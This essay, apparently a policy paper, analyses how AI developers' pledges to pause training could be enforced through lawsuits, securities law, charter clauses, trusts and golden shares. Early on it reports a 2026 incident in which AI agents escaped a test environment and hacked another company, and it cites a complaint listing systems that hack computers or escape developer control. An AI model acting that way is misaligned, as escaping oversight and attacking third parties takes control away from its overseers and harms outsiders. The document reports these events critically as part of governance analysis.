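California's unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General or a district attorney can seek a court order and up to $2,500 per violation, while private plaintiffs can seek court orders and refunds. Because a practice that breaks another statute counts as unlawful, the Attorney General could probably use the law to ask a judge to stop training that violates SB 53, instead of only collecting a fine.

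### What the states have asked courts to do

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. A state suing a developer for secretly breaking a pledge to pause would make a similar claim.

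Bonta brought the case under the unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. The complaint's caption does not mention SB 53. One likely reason is that the Act did not cover the hack, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

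The case also shows how hard it is to find out what happened inside a developer. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. If a state with subpoena power struggles to get a list of known incidents, it may also struggle to prove that a developer continued a training run for three weeks after a test result.

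Florida sued OpenAI in June under the state's deceptive-practices law, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After Florida's request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards in place. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit caused the pause, but OpenAI was already in court over alleged misrepresentations, so it had a strong reason to make sure its statement that it had paused was true. Its condition for resuming would be harder to enforce because it was much less precise.

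### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked for an order to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

The nonprofits' case also rests on the unfair competition law. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint lists five practices as unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack other people's computers, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations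 of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies for evidence on incidents such as the Hugging Face hack and on warnings by the companies' own leaders.

The plaintiffs do not need to show that anyone broke a pledge. If they won, five rivals would have to stop together, which would remove each one's main excuse for continuing. But private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that a medical association could count staff time spent countering an insurer's policy as such a loss, so the nonprofits may meet this requirement. They would then have to persuade a judge that developing a frontier model is itself unlawful or unfair, even though legislators have chosen to regulate this rather than ban it. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

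### What investors can enforce

Companies that sell shares to the public face stricter rules about what they say. Alphabet and Meta are listed, and Anthropic has filed to list. Once a registration statement takes effect, investors who buy the shares can sue the company over a material misstatement in it without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, such as in a safety framework, investors must generally prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also sue.

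Courts distinguish between statements of aspiration and statements of fact. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by investors over Hewlett-Packard's code of ethics, which its chief executive had broken, because the code expressed aspirations. By contrast, investors in Massey Energy sued over its claims about mine safety after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, and the case settled for $265 million. An AI developer that says "We have not trained past this threshold" is stating a fact that investors can test, while "We take safety seriously" is an aspiration.

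The main weakness of this law is that it compensates investors for losses, and a developer that secretly breaks a pause may make its shareholders richer. They would have a claim only if the share price fell when the truth came out, perhaps because the model had by then caused a disaster.

Securities law is more useful for bringing out information. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had reached its threshold for highly capable models. A company whose pledge could halt its revenue should also tell investors about that risk. Someone judging a pledge can therefore compare the company's safety framework with its registration statement. If the pledge is prominent in the framework but absent from the registration statement, the company's lawyers probably do not think it is binding.

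### The fines against the gain

In the earlier example, a developer gained $3.4 billion by breaking a pause for one quarter, or about $37 million a day. At that rate, it would earn back SB 53's $1 million fine in under 40 minutes. The table assumes that violations are always detected and punished, a 92-day quarter, and annual revenue of $68 billion (four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue).

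| Law | Who can sue | Maximum penalty | Compared with $3.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 3%, if each day is a violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | New York authorities | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 8%, if each day is a violation |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of the previous year's revenue, or €15 million if higher | 60% |
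| California's unfair competition law | Public prosecutors; private plaintiffs for orders and refunds | $2,500 per violation | Equal at 1.36 million violations |
| FTC Act, section 5 | FTC | Usually none until the company breaks an order | Facebook's $5 billion would exceed it |
| Securities law | Investors and the federal regulator | Mainly investors' losses | Nothing, if the share price holds |

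Counting each day as a separate violation could overstate the state penalties, since a court might treat the whole quarter as one violation. The European figure is also too high for a fast-growing company, because the maximum fine depends on the previous year's revenue. If that revenue had been a thirteenth as large, the maximum would fall from about $2 billion to about $160 million.

California's older law has the smallest fine per violation but possibly the highest total, because courts can count each misleading message separately. In 2022 a California appeals court used this approach to uphold $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. If a developer repeated a misleading pledge to millions of customers, the penalties could in principle reach billions of dollars, though a judge could set them much lower.

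Making the developer give up its profits is not enough either, since a developer with any chance of escaping punishment would still expect to profit from breaking its pledge. An order to stop training is a stronger remedy because the developer cannot pay to keep training.

### The incentive to promise less

These laws penalize developers for breaking their promises, so the easiest way to avoid liability is to promise little. A developer that promises only to "consider" pausing, instead of adopting a strict pause clause, can carry on without contradicting itself. The nonprofits' complaint may also discourage frankness. It uses executives' warnings about catastrophe as evidence against their companies, so a cautious lawyer might advise executives to stop giving such warnings.

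Part of the answer is to set a minimum that developers cannot leave out. SB 53 requires a framework, and the European code goes further by making signatories decide in advance which risks would stop them. Good-faith exceptions also help, because they let a developer publish an honest risk estimate without being punished if it turns out to be wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while giving government the power to check their claims. Those checks would have to cover what companies leave out as well as what they publish.

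Lawmakers could also let developers strengthen a framework immediately but delay any weakening by, say, 90 days, and prevent a change from applying to a trigger that has already been met. SB 53 has no such delay. If it had included a 90-day delay and covered Anthropic's pledge, the company would have remained bound until 25 May 2026, and its critics, staff and regulators would have had three months to respond.

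## Writing the duty to pause into the company's charter

A company's management can rewrite a safety framework because it wrote the framework. It has less control over the certificate of incorporation, often called the charter, which founders file with a state to create the company. Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where the board must propose any change to the certificate and a majority of the outstanding shares must approve it. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 102* explains that the certificate also limits the directors' power and discretion in running the company.

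Founders can use a company's certificate of incorporation to forbid otherwise lawful acts, such as training a model under stated conditions. Section 102 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets a term in the certificate depend on outside facts, including a decision by a named person or body. For example, a pause could begin on the day an outside evaluator reports a test result.

If the directors ignored such a term, a stockholder could ask a court to stop the training. Investors who wanted to continue would have little basis for suing directors who obeyed it, because the board never had the power to continue. The company also could not bargain the term away in a side deal. A Delaware company may promise particular stockholders that it will take or avoid certain actions, but under section 122 of the Delaware Code, such a promise is unenforceable against the company if it contradicts the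 certificate of incorporation.

### What public benefit status requires

Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies with a stated public purpose. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, their directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

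This duty is loose. Directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". If two boards saw the same worrying test result and one paused while the other continued, both would probably have complied. The status mainly helps directors who already want to pause, because it lets them justify the lost profit.

Few people can sue over how directors strike the balance. Directors owe no duty to the intended beneficiaries, so a member of the public has no claim. Stockholders can sue only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Elon Musk's side described OpenAI as an $800 billion company in his lawsuit against it. At that value, 2% would be $16 billion of stock, but after a listing, $2 million would be enough. Going public therefore makes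 this duty much easier to enforce.

A successful plaintiff would most likely get a court order rather than damages, because Delaware companies usually exempt directors from paying damages for honest misjudgements. The statute treats a failure to balance as that kind of error unless a director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Stockholders have rarely sued over this duty, and no Delaware court seems to have published a decision finding that a board struck the wrong balance. One reason may be that few of these companies have listed shares. Those that do, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

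Stockholders also get little information. The company has to report to them on its public benefit only once every two years, and it doesn't have to publish the report.

### How xAI gave up the status

A Delaware company can stop being a public benefit corporation by an ordinary majority vote of its stockholders. Delaware required a two-thirds vote until 2020, and a guide from the Association of American Law Schools (AALS, 2021) still includes an appendix on the old rule.

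Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required it to publish a yearly report based on an outsider's assessment. xAI ended its public benefit status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. A legal advocacy group found the filings, and CNBC reported them in 2025. According to a summary of that report on Dailymotion, xAI had never published an impact report, and Musk's lawyer was still calling it a public benefit corporation in court papers a year after the change.

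The filing was public all along. If a company's own lawyer can miss a change like this, a pause clause should require the company to announce any proposed amendment well before the vote.

### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter in 2018. Despite its name, the document is a statement of principles on a website, not the company's certificate of incorporation. It contains an unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger would be a more than 50% chance that the project would succeed within two years.

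The idea addresses developers' usual fear that if they stop, a rival will win the race. Most pause commitments don't deal with this problem. OpenAI promised to let a careful rival win, while Anthropic's current policy never obliges the company to give way to a better-placed rival.

The promise was weak as a legal duty because OpenAI did not name anyone to decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI or careful enough, and it left the terms of the help to future agreements. If someone argued today that Anthropic meets the description, OpenAI could answer that Anthropic is no closer to AGI than OpenAI is, or no more careful, and nobody outside OpenAI has the authority to settle the matter.

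The promise gained some legal support in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business into a public benefit corporation under the control of its original nonprofit. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists among OpenAI's commitments that the new company would use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, describes the Charter as the principles the company "will use" but obliges the company only to publish it. California can take a dispute over the memorandum to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's consent. But to enforce the stop-and-assist promise, the state would still have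 to persuade a judge that a duty to publish the principles includes a duty to follow this one.

OpenAI has not openly withdrawn the promise, and the Charter was still on its website in June 2026, but its newer statements leave the promise out. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles to guide the company's work. He came closest to the promise when he said he expected periods in which OpenAI would need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the omission as the end of the promise. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, asked OpenAI in September to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and explain how it would carry it out. Until OpenAI answers, a rival would be unwise to count on its help.

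### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its founding promises in court. He had co-founded it as a nonprofit and given it $38 million in its early years, and he claimed that its leaders had broken a charitable trust by turning it into a moneymaking business. Such a trust arises when someone gives money that the recipient must use for a charitable purpose.

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge accepted its finding, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of trust and unjust enrichment because they were filed after a three-year limit (Fortune, 2026). A claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI break the trust failed for the same reason,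 while an antitrust claim was still unresolved (SFist, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises or whether a donor can enforce them. The case is still discouraging for anyone relying on a founding promise, and few donors could have afforded to take it this far. OpenAI changed gradually over several years, so it was hard to date any breach, and a plaintiff who waited to be sure could run out of time to sue. OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk's gifts were not specific enough to create a trust, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

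### A specimen pause clause

A clause for a certificate of incorporation could avoid several of these problems. In plain words, and with details that a real company would need to negotiate, it might read:

1. A pause begins when the evaluator named in this article reports in writing that one of the company's models has a capability listed in Schedule A and that the safeguards in Schedule B are not in place. It also begins if the company has not given the evaluator the access it needs within 30 days of a request.
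2. During a pause, the company will not train that model further, release it, or use it except to test its safety. The company will not start or continue any other training run above 10²⁵ computing operations.
3. The pause ends when the evaluator reports in writing that the Schedule B safeguards work on that model.
4. The company will make every company it controls adopt this article. It will not transfer model weights, or most of its computing capacity, to anyone who has not accepted the same terms.
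5. Nobody may change or remove this article, whether by amendment, merger, conversion, a move to another state or any other means, without the consent of the holder of the Class P share. The company will publish a proposed change 90 days before any vote. No change applies to a pause that has already begun.
6. The company will issue only one Class P share. Its holder may inspect training records and may sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery, at the company's expense, for an order to stop a breach. Each day of prohibited training is a new breach.

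Without the second sentence of the first term, a developer could avoid a pause by obstructing the tests. The limit of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the size at which California's SB 53 applies, to allow for techniques that get more capability from less computing. The last sentence of the sixth term addresses Musk's difficulty with the time limit.

The party able to sue would hold a share because courts treat a charter as a contract between a company and its stockholders, and might dismiss a suit by an outsider. This Class P share would carry no right to profits. Its holder should not need to own 2% of the stock, since that threshold applies to suits over the balancing duty and this suit would enforce a flat prohibition. However, no court has ruled on such a clause.

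### Four ways round the clause

The simplest way to escape a pause clause is to amend the certificate that contains it. Section 242 of the Delaware Code allows a company to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its powers and purposes, so stockholders could delete an ordinary pause clause by majority vote if the board proposed the change. In some companies, a handful of people hold that majority. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company belonging to Anthropic's seven co-founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

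Delaware law automatically gives a class of shares its own vote on some charter amendments. In a 2024 case about Fox Corporation, the Delaware Supreme Court held that this vote covers only changes to the powers, preferences and special rights of the shares themselves. A rule about when the company may train models would probably not count, so the fifth term expressly creates a class vote. Under the Delaware Code (2018), stockholders can repeal a requirement for a larger vote only by that same larger vote. The remaining weakness is that the Class P holder, like the third party in Schelling's bet, could agree to release the company in return for something.

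*Moving to another state* replaces Delaware's law with that state's. Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink moved from Delaware to Nevada in February 2024, soon after a Delaware judge struck down his $55.8 billion pay package at Tesla, according to AP News' *Elon Musk's Neuralink moves legal home to Nevada* (2024). A majority of the shares can approve such a move, and a company can get much the same result by merging into a shell it has set up elsewhere. Where a certificate gave a class of shares a vote on "amendments" but did not mention mergers, Delaware judges have refused to apply that vote to a merger. A few words in the fifth term prevent this by giving the Class P holder a chance to block the move, but if the holder consents, the new state's courts will interpret the clause from then on.

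*Moving the work to a subsidiary* could get around the duty to pause because a certificate binds only the company that filed it. The fourth term covers companies the developer controls, but control is a matter of degree. A developer could own 40% of a joint venture, rent it chips and lend it researchers. The ban on transferring weights and computing capacity makes this harder, but the venture could still train a new model on someone else's chips. No clause can stop the founders and their best engineers from resigning and starting again elsewhere.

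A *sale of the company* through its shares leaves the clause in its certificate. But someone who buys only the weights and data centres is not bound by the seller's certificate, so the clause has to block such a sale unless the buyer accepts the terms. Public benefit status gives directors some help in refusing a buyer. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by ABC News, argued that Twitter's directors could not have refused Musk's very high offer merely because they thought him the wrong owner, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh that concern. Bankruptcy is a bigger problem. If a developer ran out of money during a long pause, a court might sell its weights to pay its creditors, and the judge might well override the clause.

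### What the developers' charters contain

No frontier developer is known to have a pause clause in its certificate of incorporation. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary companies without a public benefit duty. Anthropic's certificate defines its public benefit as building advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good, which a board could cite to justify either pausing or continuing. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reviewed earlier versions of the document, and the only moderately important news it reported was the size of the vote needed to change the powers of Anthropic's trust. Anthropic could have added a pause clause when it created several new classes of shares for its stock market listing. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company will not slow down on its own.

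OpenAI's certificate of incorporation comes closest to including a duty to pause. According to California's memorandum, it requires directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, and it removes the most obvious bad reason for refusing to pause. But it does not require a pause, so a director who sincerely believes that humanity benefits from OpenAI staying ahead can still vote to continue. Not For Private Gain also pointed out that OpenAI has never publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security issues.

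OpenAI's rule about stopping, which applies when a model reaches "critical" capabilities, is in its Preparedness Framework, a policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

OpenAI's certificate of incorporation protects the company's mission better than it protects any pause. The nonprofit must approve a change to the article that states the mission, a sale of the company's material assets, and any change, "including by way of merger or otherwise", that singles out the rights attached to the nonprofit's special shares. The nonprofit must also give California's Attorney General 21 days' notice before it agrees to a new mission or a change of control. A pause clause would need most of these same safeguards, and OpenAI was still able to raise money after accepting them. The company could add a pause clause to this structure by specifying what would trigger the pause and what it would then be prohibited from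 doing.

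## Giving trustees, a foundation or a special share the power to stop the company

The specimen clause depends on whoever holds the Class P share. The holder could be a trust, a charitable foundation or a government. Companies have given such bodies three different powers, some of which would stop a training run much faster than others.

A veto lets the holder block one kind of decision, such as a release, while management runs everything else. It takes effect as soon as the holder uses it. The power to appoint directors is slower, because the holder can only choose people it hopes will vote for a pause. If they don't, it has to remove them, find replacements and wait for the new board to instruct management, and by then the model may be on sale. An outright owner holds most of the votes, so nobody else can amend the charter or sell the company. It normally appoints the directors too, but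 it may not hear about a training run in time to act.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave its trustees the power to appoint directors. In 2023 it created a special class of stock, Class T, which only the trust holds. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) reports that the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026. The trust can also remove these directors, according to the *Form S-1* (2026) that Anthropic filed in October for its stock market listing. The trust has no claim on profits and no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally.

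The trustees cannot order a pause themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the S-1 gives them no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They would have to persuade their four directors, who may disagree with them. One of those four seats needs an additional approval, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026). Without that seat, the trust would control three of seven votes.

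An empty seat has the same effect. One of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the company's charter. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. The chief executive breaks ties under that charter, so Dario Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over a pause that summer. AI Lab Watch had complained earlier that the trust had not replaced two departed trustees or filled another board seat.

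The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the first five, and serving trustees have since appointed new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, says the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before making an appointment. Zinner's account of the final prospectus mentions advance notice to a committee of the board.

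At the listing, the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. A fifth place was vacant. Trustees own no Anthropic shares, so they lose no money if a release is late. But Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left the trust in August to become an Anthropic executive. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes for one has a reason to please the company. A rule against trustees joining the company for several years would remove that incentive.

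The trust has one power that resembles a veto, its say over Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk. But that power comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the board could amend the policy to remove that power before the trustees had a chance to use it.

### Who can change or enforce the trust

In 2023, the trustees could amend the trust by agreement with the stockholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could also amend it without the trustees. Anthropic called this power a "failsafe" for an experimental structure, and the required supermajority was to grow over time.

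Critics worried about the failsafe from the start. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. In June, Fortune (2026) called the investors' power to terminate the arrangement a "kill switch". loops found no stockholder override in the charter of September 2026, and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then secret.

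Anthropic made the trust agreement public by filing it as an exhibit to the S-1 for its listing. Four days before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque.

Since the listing, the founders have held their 50.1% of the general vote through a special share, which also elects the three directors the trust does not elect. How this affects the failsafe depends on whether the founders' votes count towards the supermajority. If they do, nobody can reach it without the founders. At a threshold of 75%, for example, the founders would also need about half of everyone else's votes. If they do not count, the public stockholders who would lose most from a pause have more influence over whether the trust survives.

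According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the founders' share lapses once their holding company has included fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The trust should therefore outlast the people who set it up.

The agreement gives outsiders little chance to enforce it. Sharma reported that investors must hold at least 10% of the voting shares, not counting the founders' special share or any that trustees own, for a year before they sue and throughout the case. A rough calculation puts the value of that stake at about $100 billion. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion. At least a third have no vote, because the fund, Amazon and Google hold non-voting stock. The calculation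 values a tenth of the rest at the $88.91 closing price that Zinner reported.

The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company can also enforce the agreement. If all three chose to ignore it, the public would need someone very wealthy to enforce it on their behalf.

The trust has appointed directors, most recently Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026. There is no public record of it removing a director or forcing a pause. It gained the right to elect a majority of directors in the same month that Anthropic dropped its pledge, and no trustee publicly objected.

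### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has more direct power over releases. After the October 2025 restructuring, it owned about 26% of the business, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can require extra safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so its veto doesn't depend on the current wording of the Preparedness Framework. Delaware's attorney general described the veto as a power over the release of models. The committee also oversees development, but its power to halt does not expressly cover training, so OpenAI could arguably hold back one model while training a stronger one.

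The attorneys general of Delaware and California made the committee part of the price of the restructuring. Besides the rules about the mission and the charter, OpenAI accepted these conditions:

- The committee stays with the nonprofit, and its chair may not sit on the company's board.
- The chair may attend the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors receive.
- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including the chair, who are not also directors of the company.
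- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The third condition was necessary because the two boards had almost the same members. At the restructuring, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist and the committee's chair, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Foundation can dismiss the company's directors, but most Foundation directors would have been dismissing themselves. Two independent directors are an improvement, but they would still be a small minority on a board of eight.

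The Foundation also has a financial interest that Anthropic's trustees lack. If halting a release cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the Foundation would lose about $13 billion on paper, and that money is meant for charity. A director could sincerely think that spending it on curing diseases would do more good than delaying one model. According to the theory of delegation, a veto holder should have no share in the profits, but the Foundation has a large one.

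Nobody outside OpenAI knows of a release that the committee has stopped. In late 2025 Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether it had ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may protect commercial secrets, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the committee quietly delays dangerous models or approves everything.

The attorneys general could also relax the conditions. Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to do so if its structure made it hard to go public at a good price.

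### Golden shares

A golden share is a special share that gives its holder a veto over specified decisions but usually no right to profits. The British government kept such shares, often with a face value of £1, in many of the companies it privatised in the 1980s. They typically let it block changes to particular articles of association, such as a 15% limit on any investor's stake.

The government did not always use its golden shares. When Ford wanted to buy the carmaker Jaguar in 1989, the government's share was valid for more than another year. Ministers preferred the sale, so they gave up the share early and Ford bought the company for £1.6 billion. A developer choosing someone to hold a veto over training should ask what could persuade that person to waive it.

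The European Court of Justice later examined several of these arrangements, because they can deter investors from other countries. In June 2002 it struck down French powers over the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and upheld Belgian powers over gas networks. Investors needed the French minister's approval before acquiring large shareholdings, and the rules stated no criteria for granting it. The Belgian minister could object only after a transaction, within 21 days, to protect energy supplies, and had to give reasons that a court could review. In 2003 the court also ruled against Britain's golden share in the airports company BAA, rejecting the argument that the share was a matter of ordinary company law.

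These rulings restrict governments, so they wouldn't directly affect a private trust. But a European state that wanted a golden share in an AI developer would do well to copy the Belgian criteria. It would probably have to argue harder for the power to approve decisions in advance, on the ground that a developer cannot recall weights once they are published or stolen.

The most forceful recent example is the golden share that the US government received when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025. It lets the government veto, among other things, changing US Steel's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh and closing certain plants early. In September US Steel announced that it would stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Commerce Secretary told the company that the government would use its veto, and US Steel backed down within days.

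The veto worked because the government could easily see the prohibited act and wanted to prevent it. It would have been much less useful if the plant's closure could have been kept secret, as a training run can be. The same government might not want to halt an AI developer, since it has favoured competitiveness over caution. It might even consent to the prohibited act in return for an unrelated favour. A government's golden share is therefore best suited to a pause that the government already supports.

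### Foundations and purpose trusts as owners

Charitable foundations control several of Denmark's largest companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug maker Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes, through a class of shares that it does not sell. In October 2025, after the company lost market share in weight-loss drugs, the foundation demanded faster changes to the board than the board would accept. The chair and six other directors left, and the foundation's chair became the company's chair the following month.

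The power to appoint directors can therefore be quick and decisive when the holder has most of the votes and is willing to use them. In this case, though, the foundation wanted the company to do better commercially, and it would be harder for a foundation to oust a board if that meant earning less.

Foundation ownership does not seem to ruin companies. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that Danish firms owned by foundations were roughly as profitable as others and lasted much longer. By one of their estimates, about 60% survived for 40 years, compared with 10% of other firms. Part of this gap probably exists because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful. The figures are still evidence against the claim that investors and customers will abandon any company whose owner cares about something besides profit. They do not show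 how such a company would cope if it gave up its main product for a year.

Thomsen and the Yale law professor Henry Hansmann also found that these firms tended to be more profitable when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's, with fewer people sitting on both, for instance. This is a correlation, but it suggests that OpenAI could separate its two boards further without harming the business.

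The clothing company Patagonia uses a purpose trust, which exists to pursue an aim and has no beneficiaries. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting stock, 2% of the total, to the Patagonia Purpose Trust. The other 98%, which carries no votes, went to a nonprofit that spends the dividends on protecting nature. The people who vote therefore do not personally benefit from the profits.

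Anthropic's trust is also a purpose trust, but unlike Patagonia's it holds only part of the power over the company. Patagonia could give its trust all the power because one family owned the company and did not need outside money. A frontier developer needs tens of billions of dollars a year, and the investors who provide the money want some protection. Purpose trusts also have no beneficiary who can sue if the trustees neglect their duty, so the trust agreement has to name an enforcer. For a pause commitment, the enforcer should be someone who would be worse off if the developer kept training, or at least someone whose job is to represent such people.

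### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's shows what can happen when a board charged with protecting a company's mission disagrees with the parent company that controls its finances. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker for $326 million in 2000, the merger agreement created an independent board that would choose its own members and protect the brand and its social mission. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and the right to appoint the chief executive.

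In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. The next year its parent company, Unilever, sold the Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's independent board sued to block the sale, a judge denied an injunction, and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by suppressing its statements about Gaza. In 2025 the board alleged that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive over his support for the brand's social mission.

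The dispute then extended to the board's membership. Unilever separated its ice cream business into a new company, Magnum, which introduced a nine-year limit on board service at the end of 2025, making the chair and two other members ineligible to continue. Magnum presented this as better governance, and term limits often are, but it also let the parent remove its most persistent opponents without having to win the argument.

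An AI developer's parent could use each of these methods. It could sell or license a model to an affiliate that the veto doesn't cover, reclassify a safety decision as an operational one, or change the qualifications for membership. A written right to forbid one defined act, such as further training of a named model, leaves less room for such disputes than a broad right to protect "the mission".

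### Information, money and tenure

A veto holder can't stop something it doesn't know about. Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to their purpose, but Morley and colleagues wrote that the company may withhold some of it, for example to protect customers' confidentiality or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trust also receives advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. These rights are useful, but a trustee can't request a test result without knowing that the test took place. It would be better if the developer sent every relevant result to the trustees and management at the same time, and told the trustees before any training run above a set size. The trustees would also need their own technical staff, since none of the four serving at the time of the listing is an AI researcher.

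The money for those staff should not depend on the developer's goodwill. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, gets its funding through a trust. The current agreement, published by the Oversight Board (2026), makes the trust irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back money it has paid in, though it can decline to pay more. A developer could similarly pay five years of its trustees' costs in advance.

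Meta's arrangement is weaker on compliance because it relies on a promise of intent. In an amendment published by the Oversight Board (2023), funders "commit that they and their respective platforms intend to follow" the Board's decisions on individual content. A veto over training should instead make any training it prohibits a breach.

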